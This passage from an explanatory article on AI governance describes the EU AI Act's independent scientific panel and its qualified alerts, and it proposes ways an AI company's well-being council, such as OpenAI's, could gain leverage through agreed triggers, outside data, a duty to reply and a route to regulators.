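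The three companies first asked for federal oversight, so the plan isn't simply an attempt to keep the government away, though it could still have that effect. According to the Chinese summary, someone who had worked with the companies' earlier safety group said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding a new organisation. The accord's signers left open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior job on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026).

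### The European Union's scientific panel

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission chooses a panel of up to 60 scientists, who must be independent of the companies that make AI systems. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its advice includes how to test these models and which are powerful enough to fall under the strictest rules.

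The panel can also send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model, require the company to reduce the risk, or restrict sales. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. If the experts lack information, they can ask the Commission to get it from the company.

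A company can't remove these experts or choose their questions. But the Commission appoints them and doesn't have to act on their alerts, so it could ignore the panel to avoid a quarrel with an AI company. The American vaccine committee shows what can happen when political leaders dislike a panel.

### What a company council could borrow

A council could agree on triggers with the company before a product is ready. Suppose OpenAI and its well-being council had agreed in October 2025 that adult mode would wait until an outside tester found that the age checks mistook fewer than 1% of minors for adults, down from an earlier 12%. In January the members could have pointed to that number instead of arguing with managers who wanted to go ahead. Even 1% of ChatGPT's users under 18 would be about a million people, so the threshold would need careful debate. The threshold also wouldn't address the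 members' other worry, that adults would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

The company could also guarantee its council data. An outside statistician might regularly send members and managers, at the same time, figures on how often ChatGPT fails to direct someone in crisis to help. OpenAI couldn't hide the results from its own staff, as drug trials do, because they have to run the product. But it could release a new feature to a random group of adults first, so that the council could compare them with users who didn't have it. Without that comparison, members, much like the VIGOR committee, wouldn't know whether the product had caused the harm.

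A duty to reply is the easiest rule for AI companies to copy. American law requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond within 90 days to safety recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The secretary can reject a recommendation but must give reasons. Any AI company could make the same promise to its council, and Meta already replies publicly to its Oversight Board within 60 days.

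It is harder for a company to give its council a regulator to report to. Members' contracts could allow them, despite their duty of confidentiality, to take a serious safety concern to a named authority, such as California's attorney general, who already has an agreement with OpenAI. Managers might then tell the council less, so members would also need a right to see the company's data. The authority would need the legal power to act on a warning and staff who could understand it, and a company can't supply either.
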